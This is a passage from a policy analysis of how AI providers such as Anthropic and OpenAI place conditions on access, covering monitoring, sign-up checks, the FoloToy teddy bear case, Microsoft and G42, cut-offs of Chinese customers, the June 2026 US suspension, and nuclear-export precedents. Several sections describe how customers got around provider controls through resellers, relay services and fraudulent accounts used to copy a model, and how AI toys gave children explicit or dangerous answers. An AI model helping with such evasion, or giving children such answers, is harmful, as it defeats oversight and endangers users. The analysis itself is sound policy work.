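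The provider therefore needs a second check, in which another automated system or a person reads the surrounding conversation and reviews what else the account has been doing. If this check clears 99 percent of the harmless flags and keeps 95 percent of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 94 real cases remain, which a small team could investigate properly. But the check requires stored records, so if the provider has agreed not to keep a customer's data, it may have to act on the first flag or not at all.

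A provider that confirms a violation can warn or suspend the customer. Anthropic says that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the customer broke the rules, which is sensible given the numbers above. Most blocks therefore probably have no further consequence.

Even perfect records would leave large gaps in what a provider knows about its customers. It can't see what a customer does with an open-weight model or a competitor's API, so a ministry in Kenya could use Claude for routine letters and another model for questionable projects. The provider also can't see what people do with the answers they get.

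The provider also may not know who is asking. "How do I light a match?" is a reasonable question from an adult on a camping trip but an alarming one from a four-year-old talking to a teddy bear. A toymaker's software normally sends instructions along with the child's words, and these presumably tell the model to act like a toy. A provider could search for such instructions to find the toys running on its models. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help protect minors, but a consumer group found the best-known case before OpenAI did.

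### Checking customers at the door

That group, the US PIRG Education Fund, also tested how easy it is to sign up as a developer. In a March 2026 report, it found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, and each took less than 15 minutes.

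Anthropic's question may not have made much difference. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC story, names Anthropic's platform as one of the three. It adds that developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations never saw Anthropic's extra guidelines on products for minors. If that is right, a toymaker could have avoided the guidelines by signing up as an individual. The question is still worth asking because it gives the provider a list of companies to check later, and a false answer makes it easy to justify closing an account.

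Cybersecurity gets more serious checks. Anthropic's policy allows a company to test its own network for weaknesses, but the filters may block the work anyway because the requests look much like an attacker's. Anthropic has a verification programme for security researchers meant for such cases, and a similar one for the life sciences, where vaccine research can look like weapons research. OpenAI has offered a comparable scheme for security workers since February 2026.

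These programmes have a big advantage over ordinary monitoring because honest customers want to take part. A bank's security team will happily send documents to a provider in return for a more useful tool, while a criminal has to forge an identity or use the tool with its standard filters. The check mainly establishes who the customer is and what it says it does. It doesn't show whether the bank patches the flaws it finds or protects its account from thieves. A provider could make continued access depend on such practices, and these programmes would be a natural place to start because their customers already accept scrutiny.

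### The teddy bear

The clearest case of a provider punishing a careless foreign customer involves FoloToy, a Singapore company that made a talking teddy bear called Kumma. Owners could choose which company's AI the bear used, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma, running on GPT-4o, had explained sexual fetishes in detail to testers posing as children. PIRG also reported that, running on a model from the French company Mistral, the bear had told them where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

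OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report, according to Harding. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, announced a safety audit of all its products, and resumed sales after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". It said it had strengthened its content filters and child-safety rules.

It's unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that FoloToy also listed on its website that the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI told PIRG the following March that FoloToy was still suspended, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been lying,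 or it may have opened another account, which PIRG's sign-up test suggests would have been easy.

When PIRG retested FoloToy's bear in December 2025, it no longer taught children about matches or kinks. This is evidence of changed conduct, and there isn't much of it elsewhere. But OpenAI's suspension was only one of the pressures on FoloToy, and perhaps not the largest, since newspapers around the world had covered the story just before Christmas. The suspension also can't directly explain why the advice about matches stopped, because that advice had come from Mistral's model. FoloToy probably changed its own filters as well, though the bear may instead have been running a different model when PIRG retested it.

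If FoloToy did move to Coze, it replaced OpenAI within a couple of weeks. OpenAI had little leverage because a toy doesn't need a frontier model to tell bedtime stories. FoloToy would have faced the same embarrassment with any supplier.

OpenAI's response also didn't reach many other toymakers. PIRG found more than 20 toys for sale online that claimed to use OpenAI's models, and at least five that claimed to use Google's despite its ban. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, and two of them, Alilo's rabbit and a $120 stuffed panda, gave sexually explicit answers and dangerous advice. The panda listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a quick check before launch could easily have missed the problem.

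Amazon, a retailer, did more about AI toys than any AI provider. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo, and was requiring sellers of AI toys to get advance approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Amazon has an advantage over AI providers because it knows what the product is and who will play with it.

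Amazon removed the Miko brand's toys even though PIRG had seen improvements in the Miko 3 robot since PIRG's earlier tests. This gives toymakers less reason to be careful, unless the new approval process lets the better toys back in. California and New York had already gone further, passing four- and five-year bans on the sale of certain AI toys, which take effect in early 2027.

### Microsoft and G42

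G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government there, had much more to lose than FoloToy, a small customer. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that G42 would run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft (2024) said its deal with G42 came with a binding agreement that the two companies had developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Both companies committed to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development of AI. They described these requirements publicly only in general terms. An outsider could roughly check some of the trade commitments by looking at whose equipment G42 buys. The commitment to "responsible AI" is much harder to check without knowing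 which tests G42 has to run and what happens if a model fails them.

G42 did change its business. Five months after the deal, Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) said that the companies were carrying out the agreement with oversight from both governments. G42 had also adopted a policy that year against doing business with certain entities. But the largest change, phasing out Chinese hardware, had started earlier. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company was doing this because it couldn't work with both sides.

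So the agreement can't have caused the whole shift. G42 probably shifted because it wanted to keep getting American technology, since Xiao more or less said so. G42 is therefore a good example of leverage over a company's choice of suppliers, which is mainly what Washington cared about.

The evidence on safety is weaker. The two companies launched a Responsible AI Foundation in February 2025. Its first hire, Laura Haaber Ihle, a researcher from Northeastern University, told The National (2025) that the resources behind it were "unparalleled", but she had just joined and is not the best judge of it. The foundation's research, which may well be good, also doesn't show that G42 tests its own products more carefully or has ever held one back.

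Microsoft does have continuing leverage over G42. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement describes a government cloud that G42's subsidiary Core42 runs on Azure. G42 would lose a great deal if Microsoft withdrew in any year of the arrangement. This dependence is also a risk for Abu Dhabi, because a dispute with Microsoft would harm government offices that might have nothing to do with it.

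### Customers who lie

G42 dealt with its supplier openly. Contracts work much less well on customers who hide who they are.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers had lied about who they were and what the work was for, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Monitoring was partly successful, because the victims might otherwise have learned about the campaign much later or never. But there is no reason to expect that the hackers adopted better safety practices as a result. A provider can at most slow such a customer down, and the customer can then try an open-weight model.

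In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, in more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as a busy but ordinary customer. A provider can see the pattern only by connecting the accounts, for instance through payment details or timing.

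According to Anthropic, the companies got in through unauthorized resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Anthropic's policy now specifically bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the software in use. The ban gives Anthropic clear grounds to close such accounts but does little to make opening new ones harder.

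Resale weakens most of the ways a provider can impose conditions on customers. A student who buys Claude from an unauthorised reseller because Anthropic doesn't sell it in their country never agrees to Anthropic's terms or shows Anthropic an ID. Monitoring is also harder, because one account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people. The safeguards built into the model still apply to every request, so the student gets the same refusals as any other user.

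### What enforcement figures can show

Fraud on this scale makes enforcement figures hard to interpret. If Anthropic closed all 24,000 accounts, a table of enforcement actions would show 24,000 bans, but only three companies were behind them, and all three still develop AI. A provider that got better at connecting accounts could ban the same three companies after only 2,000 accounts, and it would report fewer bans even though its enforcement had improved.

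Rising numbers are just as ambiguous. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024. By then, OpenAI had more users, allowed image uploads in more of its products, and had invested in reviewing and reporting. Any of these changes could have raised the count without an increase in the rate of abuse. The reports may well have helped protect children, which is reason enough to send them, but they don't show whether customers behaved better or worse.

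No such count includes customers that read the policy, change their plans and never cause a problem, which is the outcome supporters of access conditions most want. This probably happens. Klyman expects companies to comply more than individuals do because corporate lawyers are cautious, and the insurer's legal department could plausibly insist on human review because the contract requires it. But Portuguese and EU law might have led the insurer to do the same thing anyway. Separating the contract's effect from the law's would require comparing similar companies with and without the condition, preferably in a country with no such law. None of the providers has published such a comparison.

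Most of the evidence is therefore about requests that providers blocked and accounts they closed. Kumma is a rare exception because PIRG tested the same product before and after. Outsiders can test a toy this way because anyone can buy one and talk to it, but they don't have that access to the insurer's claims department.

The provider could, though, without reading anyone's claim file, by asking the insurer how often its reviewers change the model's recommendation. Suppose 3 percent of the refusals the model recommends are wrong. Out of 200 refusals, about six would be mistakes, and a reviewer who caught every mistake would have only a 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2 percent chance of finding nothing to change. A reviewer who caught half of them would have about a 5 percent chance. An insurer that reports 200 refusals and no changes therefore probably has a reviewer who isn't really checking them, or a model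 that makes far fewer mistakes than expected.

To invent a plausible number, the insurer would have to lie in writing to a supplier that can cut it off. Most companies would hesitate to do that, and an occasional audit would make the lie riskier. Anthropic's usage policy requires the review but doesn't require customers to keep any record of it.

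## What customers did when access was cut off

Three times since 2024, a whole group of customers has lost access to an American provider's models. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked API traffic from China. In September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies with majority owners in China and a few other countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners without a licence, and Anthropic switched off two models for everyone.

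These cases are good evidence of how easily customers can replace a provider, but weaker evidence about safety conditions on access, because nobody could keep access by behaving more safely. OpenAI excluded customers by location, Anthropic by ownership and the US government by nationality. Shanghai start-ups lost access whether or not they tested their products carefully, so losing it gave them no reason to test.

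### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that China wasn't among the 188 countries and regions OpenAI supported. But OpenAI had enforced the restriction lightly, as *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* explains, and many Chinese developers had built products on its models. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed them that it would block their traffic from 9 July, which gave them about two weeks to find an alternative.

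Chinese AI companies offered OpenAI's customers free tokens to switch (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The first offer came from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, which announced a "special house-moving plan", according to the South China Morning Post. Zhipu offered 150 million tokens. Alibaba's cloud arm offered 22 million and help with the move. Baidu offered 50 million, plus extra tokens to match the customer's previous usage at OpenAI. Tencent offered new users 100 million, as Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reported.

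The free tokens were worth less than they sound. At a price of, say, $5 per million, 150 million tokens would be worth $750, enough to test an application properly but not to run a popular one for long. The offers mainly made switching cheaper. Baidu moved customers for free but charged for further training, rewriting prompts and custom development, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Those are probably the expensive parts of a move.

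Offers like these can weaken a provider's leverage even if the rival's model has not improved. The Portuguese insurer would accept conditions costing up to 20, 5 of which reflected the cost of switching. If the rival pays the switching cost, the limit falls to 15.

Most of this would probably have happened within a year or two without the block. More than a hundred Chinese models were already on the market, according to TechNode. Alibaba had launched its own in April 2023, and Daily Sabah (2024) reported the company's claim that its Qwen-plus model was much cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4. The Chinese government had also wanted self-reliance in technology for years. The block gave developers a deadline and brought their new suppliers some customers who might otherwise have delayed switching. The case that it improved the Chinese models is much weaker.

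OpenAI had little leverage over these developers to lose. They were already breaking its terms by using the API from China, so they were unlikely to come forward for an audit.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's exclusion reached further, covering any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate", as RTÉ reported. Customers inside China were already barred, so the new rule mostly affected Chinese-owned businesses elsewhere, such as a Singapore games studio with a parent in Shenzhen. Buying Claude through a cloud company didn't get around the rule.

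Anthropic told Bloomberg that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology and further military applications (*Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the ban in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and expected some of the business to go to competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

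Zhipu again responded quickly, releasing a migration kit for Claude users within hours, at a fraction of Claude's price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Customers could switch by changing the web address their software sent requests to, according to Telecom Live's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). That takes almost no programming, although a careful company would still have to check that the new model gave acceptable answers.

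The studio in Singapore could also have gone to another American provider. Anthropic has since described itself as the only frontier AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. So some of the customers it lost may have remained subject to American safeguards under OpenAI's or Google's terms.

Other customers kept using Claude despite the ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes "transfer station" services that relay requests through Claude accounts overseas. Anthropic looks for them using clues such as the time zone on a user's computer. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 also suggest that some customers got around the ban.

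This is the best evidence in the three cases that frontier providers have leverage. A company that uses an unauthorised reseller and risks losing its account, when it could switch to a cheaper model in an afternoon, must think Claude is much better. But some of these companies wanted Claude's answers to train competing models, so Claude is worth more to them than to an ordinary customer.

Anthropic didn't try to use that leverage to get safer conduct. It could have kept serving subsidiaries that accepted identity checks and stored their data for inspection. But a subsidiary's promises wouldn't have resolved Anthropic's stated worry if its parent company or the Chinese government could override them. Under the rule, companies could regain access only by selling shares until the Chinese stake fell to 50 percent, which wouldn't change how they used AI.

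Here too, the trend began before the exclusion. A week later, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) wrote that self-reliance was "deeply ingrained" and that forward-thinking companies wouldn't stake their future on American AI. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in making a ban look harmless, and the resellers' business suggests that many companies disagreed. But The Decoder also wrote that China already had several strong models, so much of the routine work would have moved to them anyway.

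### What governments asked for after June 2026

The June 2026 suspension cut everyone off from Fable 5 for 19 days. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that the immediate harm to Europe was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and comparable to Fable, open models were only months behind, and European governments hadn't yet built American models deeply into their work. Most large organisations take longer than 19 days to choose a supplier, so many customers could wait. Their waiting doesn't show what they would do if a suspension lasted a year.

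Governments reacted more strongly than that, but few of them wanted to stop using American models. Two days after the suspension, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). He wanted "redundancy" in the models that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*). A country can have other models available for redundancy and still use Claude every day.

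At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners, and a diplomat said Macron planned to push for Europe to be included, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and the Commission also took the episode as another sign that Europe needed stronger technology of its own (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

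Austria went furthest in trying to keep the supplier, urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Servers in Vienna wouldn't have stopped the June order, because it applied to an American company and to foreigners wherever they were. Hosting might still help by giving Europe something to withhold. AI Frontiers argues that a provider short of computing power has a reason to treat Europe as a partner if it relies on European data centres, and that Washington would lose more by cutting Europe off.

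In September the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). So one of the first things Europe obtained after Washington suspended access was more access to the same product. That was sensible, because the agency needs to find flaws before attackers do, but it also makes Europe slightly more dependent on Anthropic.

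### How much leverage each response leaves

These responses leave a provider with quite different amounts of leverage. The insurer's original limit was 100 − (85 − 5) = 20.

If the insurer keeps Claude but tests another model in advance as a standby, its switching cost falls from 5 to 1. The most it will accept in conditions then falls from 20 to 100 − (85 − 1) = 16, so the provider keeps four-fifths of its leverage. The provider mostly loses the ability to do damage by cutting off access suddenly, since the insurer no longer needs weeks of emergency work to replace the model. A provider that wants human review of refused claims has little need for that ability.

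Once the insurer has switched entirely, the switching cost works against the frontier provider. The insurer returns only if 100 − c − 5 is at least 85, so c can't exceed 10. The provider has lost half its leverage over this customer even though neither model has changed, and it can't influence what the insurer does unless the insurer returns.

The effect of guaranteeing access depends on the exceptions. If the provider and its government promise never to withdraw the model, they can't threaten to do so, and any conditions have to rely on extra benefits. If they promise to withdraw it only for breaking published safety rules, the limit for those rules stays at 20, while the limit for demands about trade or foreign policy falls to zero.

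A guarantee with a safety exception is therefore the best of the three for spreading safety practices, and it is close to what Macron and the Commission might accept. It would also require the largest concession from the US government, which would have to give up a power it had just used for the first time.

A standby is easier to arrange because Canada doesn't need anyone's permission. A second American provider would protect a customer against trouble at one company, but much less against a US government order, which could cover both. Suppose a customer has a 10 percent chance of losing Anthropic's models to such an order in a given year. If the risk of losing OpenAI's models were equal and independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. If 40 percent of orders against Anthropic also covered OpenAI, it would be at least 4 percent. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to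 want a standby that isn't American, even if it is worse.

### What had been funded by December 2026

The announcements add up to a lot of money, but by early December much less of it was committed.

| Project | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's funding round | €3 billion | Raised in September |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Committed in October, payable in stages |
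| Canadian computing capacity | Backing for 500 megawatts | Proposed in the 2026 budget |
| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion at first | Agreed, due to start in the second quarter of 2027 |
| EU Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion target | Proposed, with no fixed budget |

Mistral, the EU's strongest AI developer, raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Four days after the suspension, Nolan (2026) had already reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, which is €3 billion at the exchange rate Nolan used. Companies rarely get as far as discussing a price in four days, so the talks had probably started before the suspension, and Mistral raised roughly what it had been seeking. The suspension may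 have helped it find investors or get better terms, but there is no sign that it made the round bigger.

Mistral released a new model in October and promoted it as a bet on European sovereignty. The suspension helped Mistral market the model, but four months is a short time to plan, train and release a large model from scratch.

Canada's largest commitment is to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments. The Canadian prime minister's office, in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), describes a "planned" investment of up to C$1.6 billion, made in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, wrote that Canada had already acquired its stake.

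Those promises include at least 1,000 technical jobs, $1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in Canada, and a Canadian headquarters. Cohere will also keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Of these responses, this comes closest to offering something valuable in return for safer conduct, but it is vague. A government that pays a developer in stages could ask for published test results before each payment, much as Canada is asking about jobs.

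Canada would probably have spent much of this money anyway, because most of its reasons for investing predated the suspension. Carney had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June, eight days before the suspension, and it already treated dependence on foreign cloud companies as a weakness. Cohere had announced in April that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). Carney also linked the suspension to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which buys more than 70 percent of Canada's exports (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The suspension may well have led Canada to take a larger stake or to take it sooner.

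In its November budget plans, the Canadian government proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). The American chipmaker Nvidia is one of the private investors in Cohere, Canada's alternative to American models.

The EU's plans are bigger and less certain. It had an AI investment plan from April 2025, and on 3 June 2026 the Commission published a package that aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software over ten years. Nolan reports that the Commission hadn't confirmed how to finance it. On 25 November the Commission proposed the equity fund alongside a law on quantum technology, but the law only "lays the groundwork" for the fund, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity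 Fund*.

The fund is meant to attract six private euros for every public one, which puts the public share at about €7 billion (Gupta, 2026, *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*). The night after the announcement, EU leaders failed to agree on the budget that would supply part of that share.

Judging by the EU's record, the European Future AI Lab is more likely to succeed than the fund, because it is a single institution with a start date. European countries agreed to set it up with companies to rely less on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment, and in 2019 it reached 40 to 45 percent of that. With its 2022 Chips Act, it aimed for 20 percent of the world chip market by 2030, and the Commission now forecasts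 11.7 percent. The EU has done much better when it bought the technology itself, as it did with supercomputers.

Still, according to AI Frontiers, Anthropic had agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a single group of data centres. The lab's initial funding would cover about one month of that. The lab might produce a decent backup for some purposes, but it is very unlikely to replace Claude for a customer that needs the best model.

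On 3 December eight large European groups promised to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. This later pledge is even harder to value because some of the groups might have made it without a summit.

New procurement rules could matter more than new money, because a government that must buy from local suppliers creates demand for them every year. But the June package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 percent of cloud contracts. American companies could compete for the rest, and member states would decide how to enforce the rules. Cristina Caffarra, who founded a group that promotes European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. She is not neutral, but if she is right, the United States used pressure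 to keep the leverage it gets from Europe's dependence on American technology.

The Commission wrote those rules before the suspension, so they show Europe's position on 11 June rather than its response. AI Frontiers adds that the EU had already scaled down its plans for giant AI data centres and repeatedly delayed its cloud law. The EU had plans to become less dependent, but it was falling behind on them. If it now passes the law and opens the lab on time, the suspension will have helped, although it didn't inspire the law or the goal.

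### What the traffic figures show

Customers' behavior can be quite different from what governments announce, and traffic on OpenRouter is a rough measure of that behavior. In the combined figures from Graylin and Rosenwasser and from Evli, Chinese models' share of that traffic rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 20 percent in June 2025 and 48 percent in June 2026.

Chinese models' share on OpenRouter grew by around 3 percentage points a month between late 2024 and June 2025, and by about 2.3 points a month over the following year, which includes Anthropic's ownership rule. There is no sign that the rule sped up this growth. The earlier rise fits better with the arrival of cheap, capable Chinese models in early 2025 than with the July 2024 block, which had no visible effect on OpenRouter by the end of that year.

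This is a weak test, because the two sources may count traffic differently and most OpenRouter customers hadn't lost access. A Shanghai start-up that moved directly from OpenAI to Alibaba wouldn't appear in the figures. The figures can show whether other developers also moved because they feared losing access, but there is little sign of this before June 2026.

The figures end too early to measure the effect of the June suspension. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, which suggests that customers hadn't left in large numbers worldwide in the months after it. But a fast-growing company can lose a lot of foreign business without its total revenue falling, and a customer that adds a second supplier may keep paying the first one just as much.

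A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5 for 19 days and learned that a model can disappear overnight, but only the foreign customers learned that their nationality could be the reason. Suppose the share of German companies with a second supplier rose from 40 to 55 percent over the next six months, while the share of American companies rose from 40 to 50 percent. About 5 of the 15 points would reflect the fear of being cut off for being foreign, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The other 10 would reflect the outage itself, falling prices and everything else that affected both countries.

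It would also help to know whether the second model was another closed American model or an open-weight one. AWS sells models from several developers and knows where its customers are, so it could make both comparisons from its billing records.

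## What nuclear and weapons-technology suppliers achieved

None of the three AI cut-offs let customers keep access by behaving more safely. Nuclear suppliers have offered their customers roughly that bargain since the 1950s. American controls on armed drones, satellite navigation and encryption software are shorter tests, with mostly less encouraging results.

### The nuclear bargain

A country that wants nuclear power needs reactors, fuel and trained staff. Few countries could supply these in 1953, when Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, the model for some of the AI proposals. Under the bargain that developed, the buyer gets all three. In return, it promises to use them only for peaceful purposes and lets inspectors, usually from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), check that it does. Nuclear officials call these inspections "safeguards", a word that in AI can refer to a model's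 filters.

The hardest part of the bargain concerns two technologies that can produce material for either reactor fuel or bombs. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in nature to up to 5 percent in ordinary reactor fuel and about 90 percent in weapons. The early steps take most of the work. If an enrichment plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, reaching 5 percent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths.

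Suppliers have therefore preferred to sell fuel rather than enrichment plants. A country that buys fuel has to keep going back to its supplier, much as an API customer does, while a country with its own plant can continue without the supplier, like someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

American law sets out the bargain in nine conditions, listed in the Arms Control Association's (2026) analysis of the Saudi agreement. Among other things, the buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing what it receives. If the buyer tests a nuclear bomb, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied.

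### How France held up the other suppliers

Canada sold India a research reactor in the 1950s without requiring inspections, partly because the IAEA didn't exist yet, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British archives. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The United States had supplied heavy water for India's programme, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

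Washington responded by bringing together seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They soon agreed on a list of equipment they would export only if the buyer accepted inspections. They couldn't agree on whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors or only those that used imports. Under the weaker rule, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and make bomb material at a plant it had built itself nearby.

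In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers wanted the stricter rule and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused. It hadn't signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it didn't want to look like a member of a cartel of nuclear "haves". American officials had already warned that other suppliers might ignore common limits if they expected France to undercut them. The group published the weaker rules in 1978 and, according to Stewart, didn't hold another full meeting until 1991.

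Pakistan benefited from the gap. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan under American pressure, but Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained from the European company URENCO. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it very fast, and it needs an inverter to control its motor. Inverters also have many ordinary industrial uses, so the suppliers' list didn't cover them. Britain noticed Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976, but the suppliers weren't meeting as a group, so British officials had to approach other countries one by one. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Regular meetings would have made it easier to agree on controls, but Pakistan was moving so fast that the controls might only have delayed it.

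The suppliers met again after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. France had meanwhile decided to join the NPT. In 1992, 18 years after India's test, they agreed to make significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on inspection of all the recipient's current and future nuclear sites. They also agreed that year on controls for goods like inverters.

### Acting alone, and making exceptions

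In 1978, long before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule, the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required even existing customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. These customers included India, whose Tarapur power station ran on American fuel under a 1963 agreement. India refused, the United States stopped supplying the fuel, and in 1982 France took over with American consent. Tarapur kept running under inspection, but India still did not let inspectors into its weapons sites.

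The condition failed with India, and other customers learned that Washington could change the terms of a signed deal. It may still have done some good in the long run. By 1992, most members of the group had announced some form of the rule themselves, which made it much easier for the group to adopt jointly.

Even the shared rule had exceptions. Russia supplied India after the Cold War, and China later supplied Pakistan, although neither buyer had opened all its sites to inspectors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2008 the whole group exempted India at Washington's urging, which let India buy reactors and fuel for its inspected civilian sites while keeping its weapons.

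The exemption brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection, which is a real gain. The Bush administration also argued that the deal would lead to sales of American reactors, but no American company has sold India one since. The exemption's main drawback is the precedent it set, because India refused the condition for decades and got the benefit anyway.

### From the Emirates to Saudi Arabia

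In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms the United States had yet set and gave up enrichment and reprocessing entirely. Supporters call this the "Gold Standard", and Taiwan later accepted it too, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The Emirates got a working nuclear industry, with four large reactors built by South Korea. Washington also promised not to give better terms to any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons, and the Emirates could ask to renegotiate if it did.

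Talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia on nuclear cooperation stalled for more than a decade because Saudi Arabia wouldn't give up uranium enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. That agreement, which dates from 1997, gives IAEA inspectors more information and access, including to places a country hasn't declared, and 144 countries have ratified one. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two governments signed a deal in July 2026.

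Saudi Arabia instead accepts extra inspections at "covered sites", where it works with the United States. The IAEA can visit these at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there. If a visit doesn't resolve a question, the two governments must consult the agency, but Saudi Arabia apparently doesn't have to open any other site. In a November 2026 brief against the deal, the Arms Control Association says that inspectors wouldn't have access to centrifuge workshops that contain no nuclear material.

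The agreement could also lead to a Saudi enrichment plant that uses American technology, if both governments approve after a two-year study. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent at first and up to 20 percent after a second study. The United States has never before given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Some of the terms may be in two classified side letters, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026).

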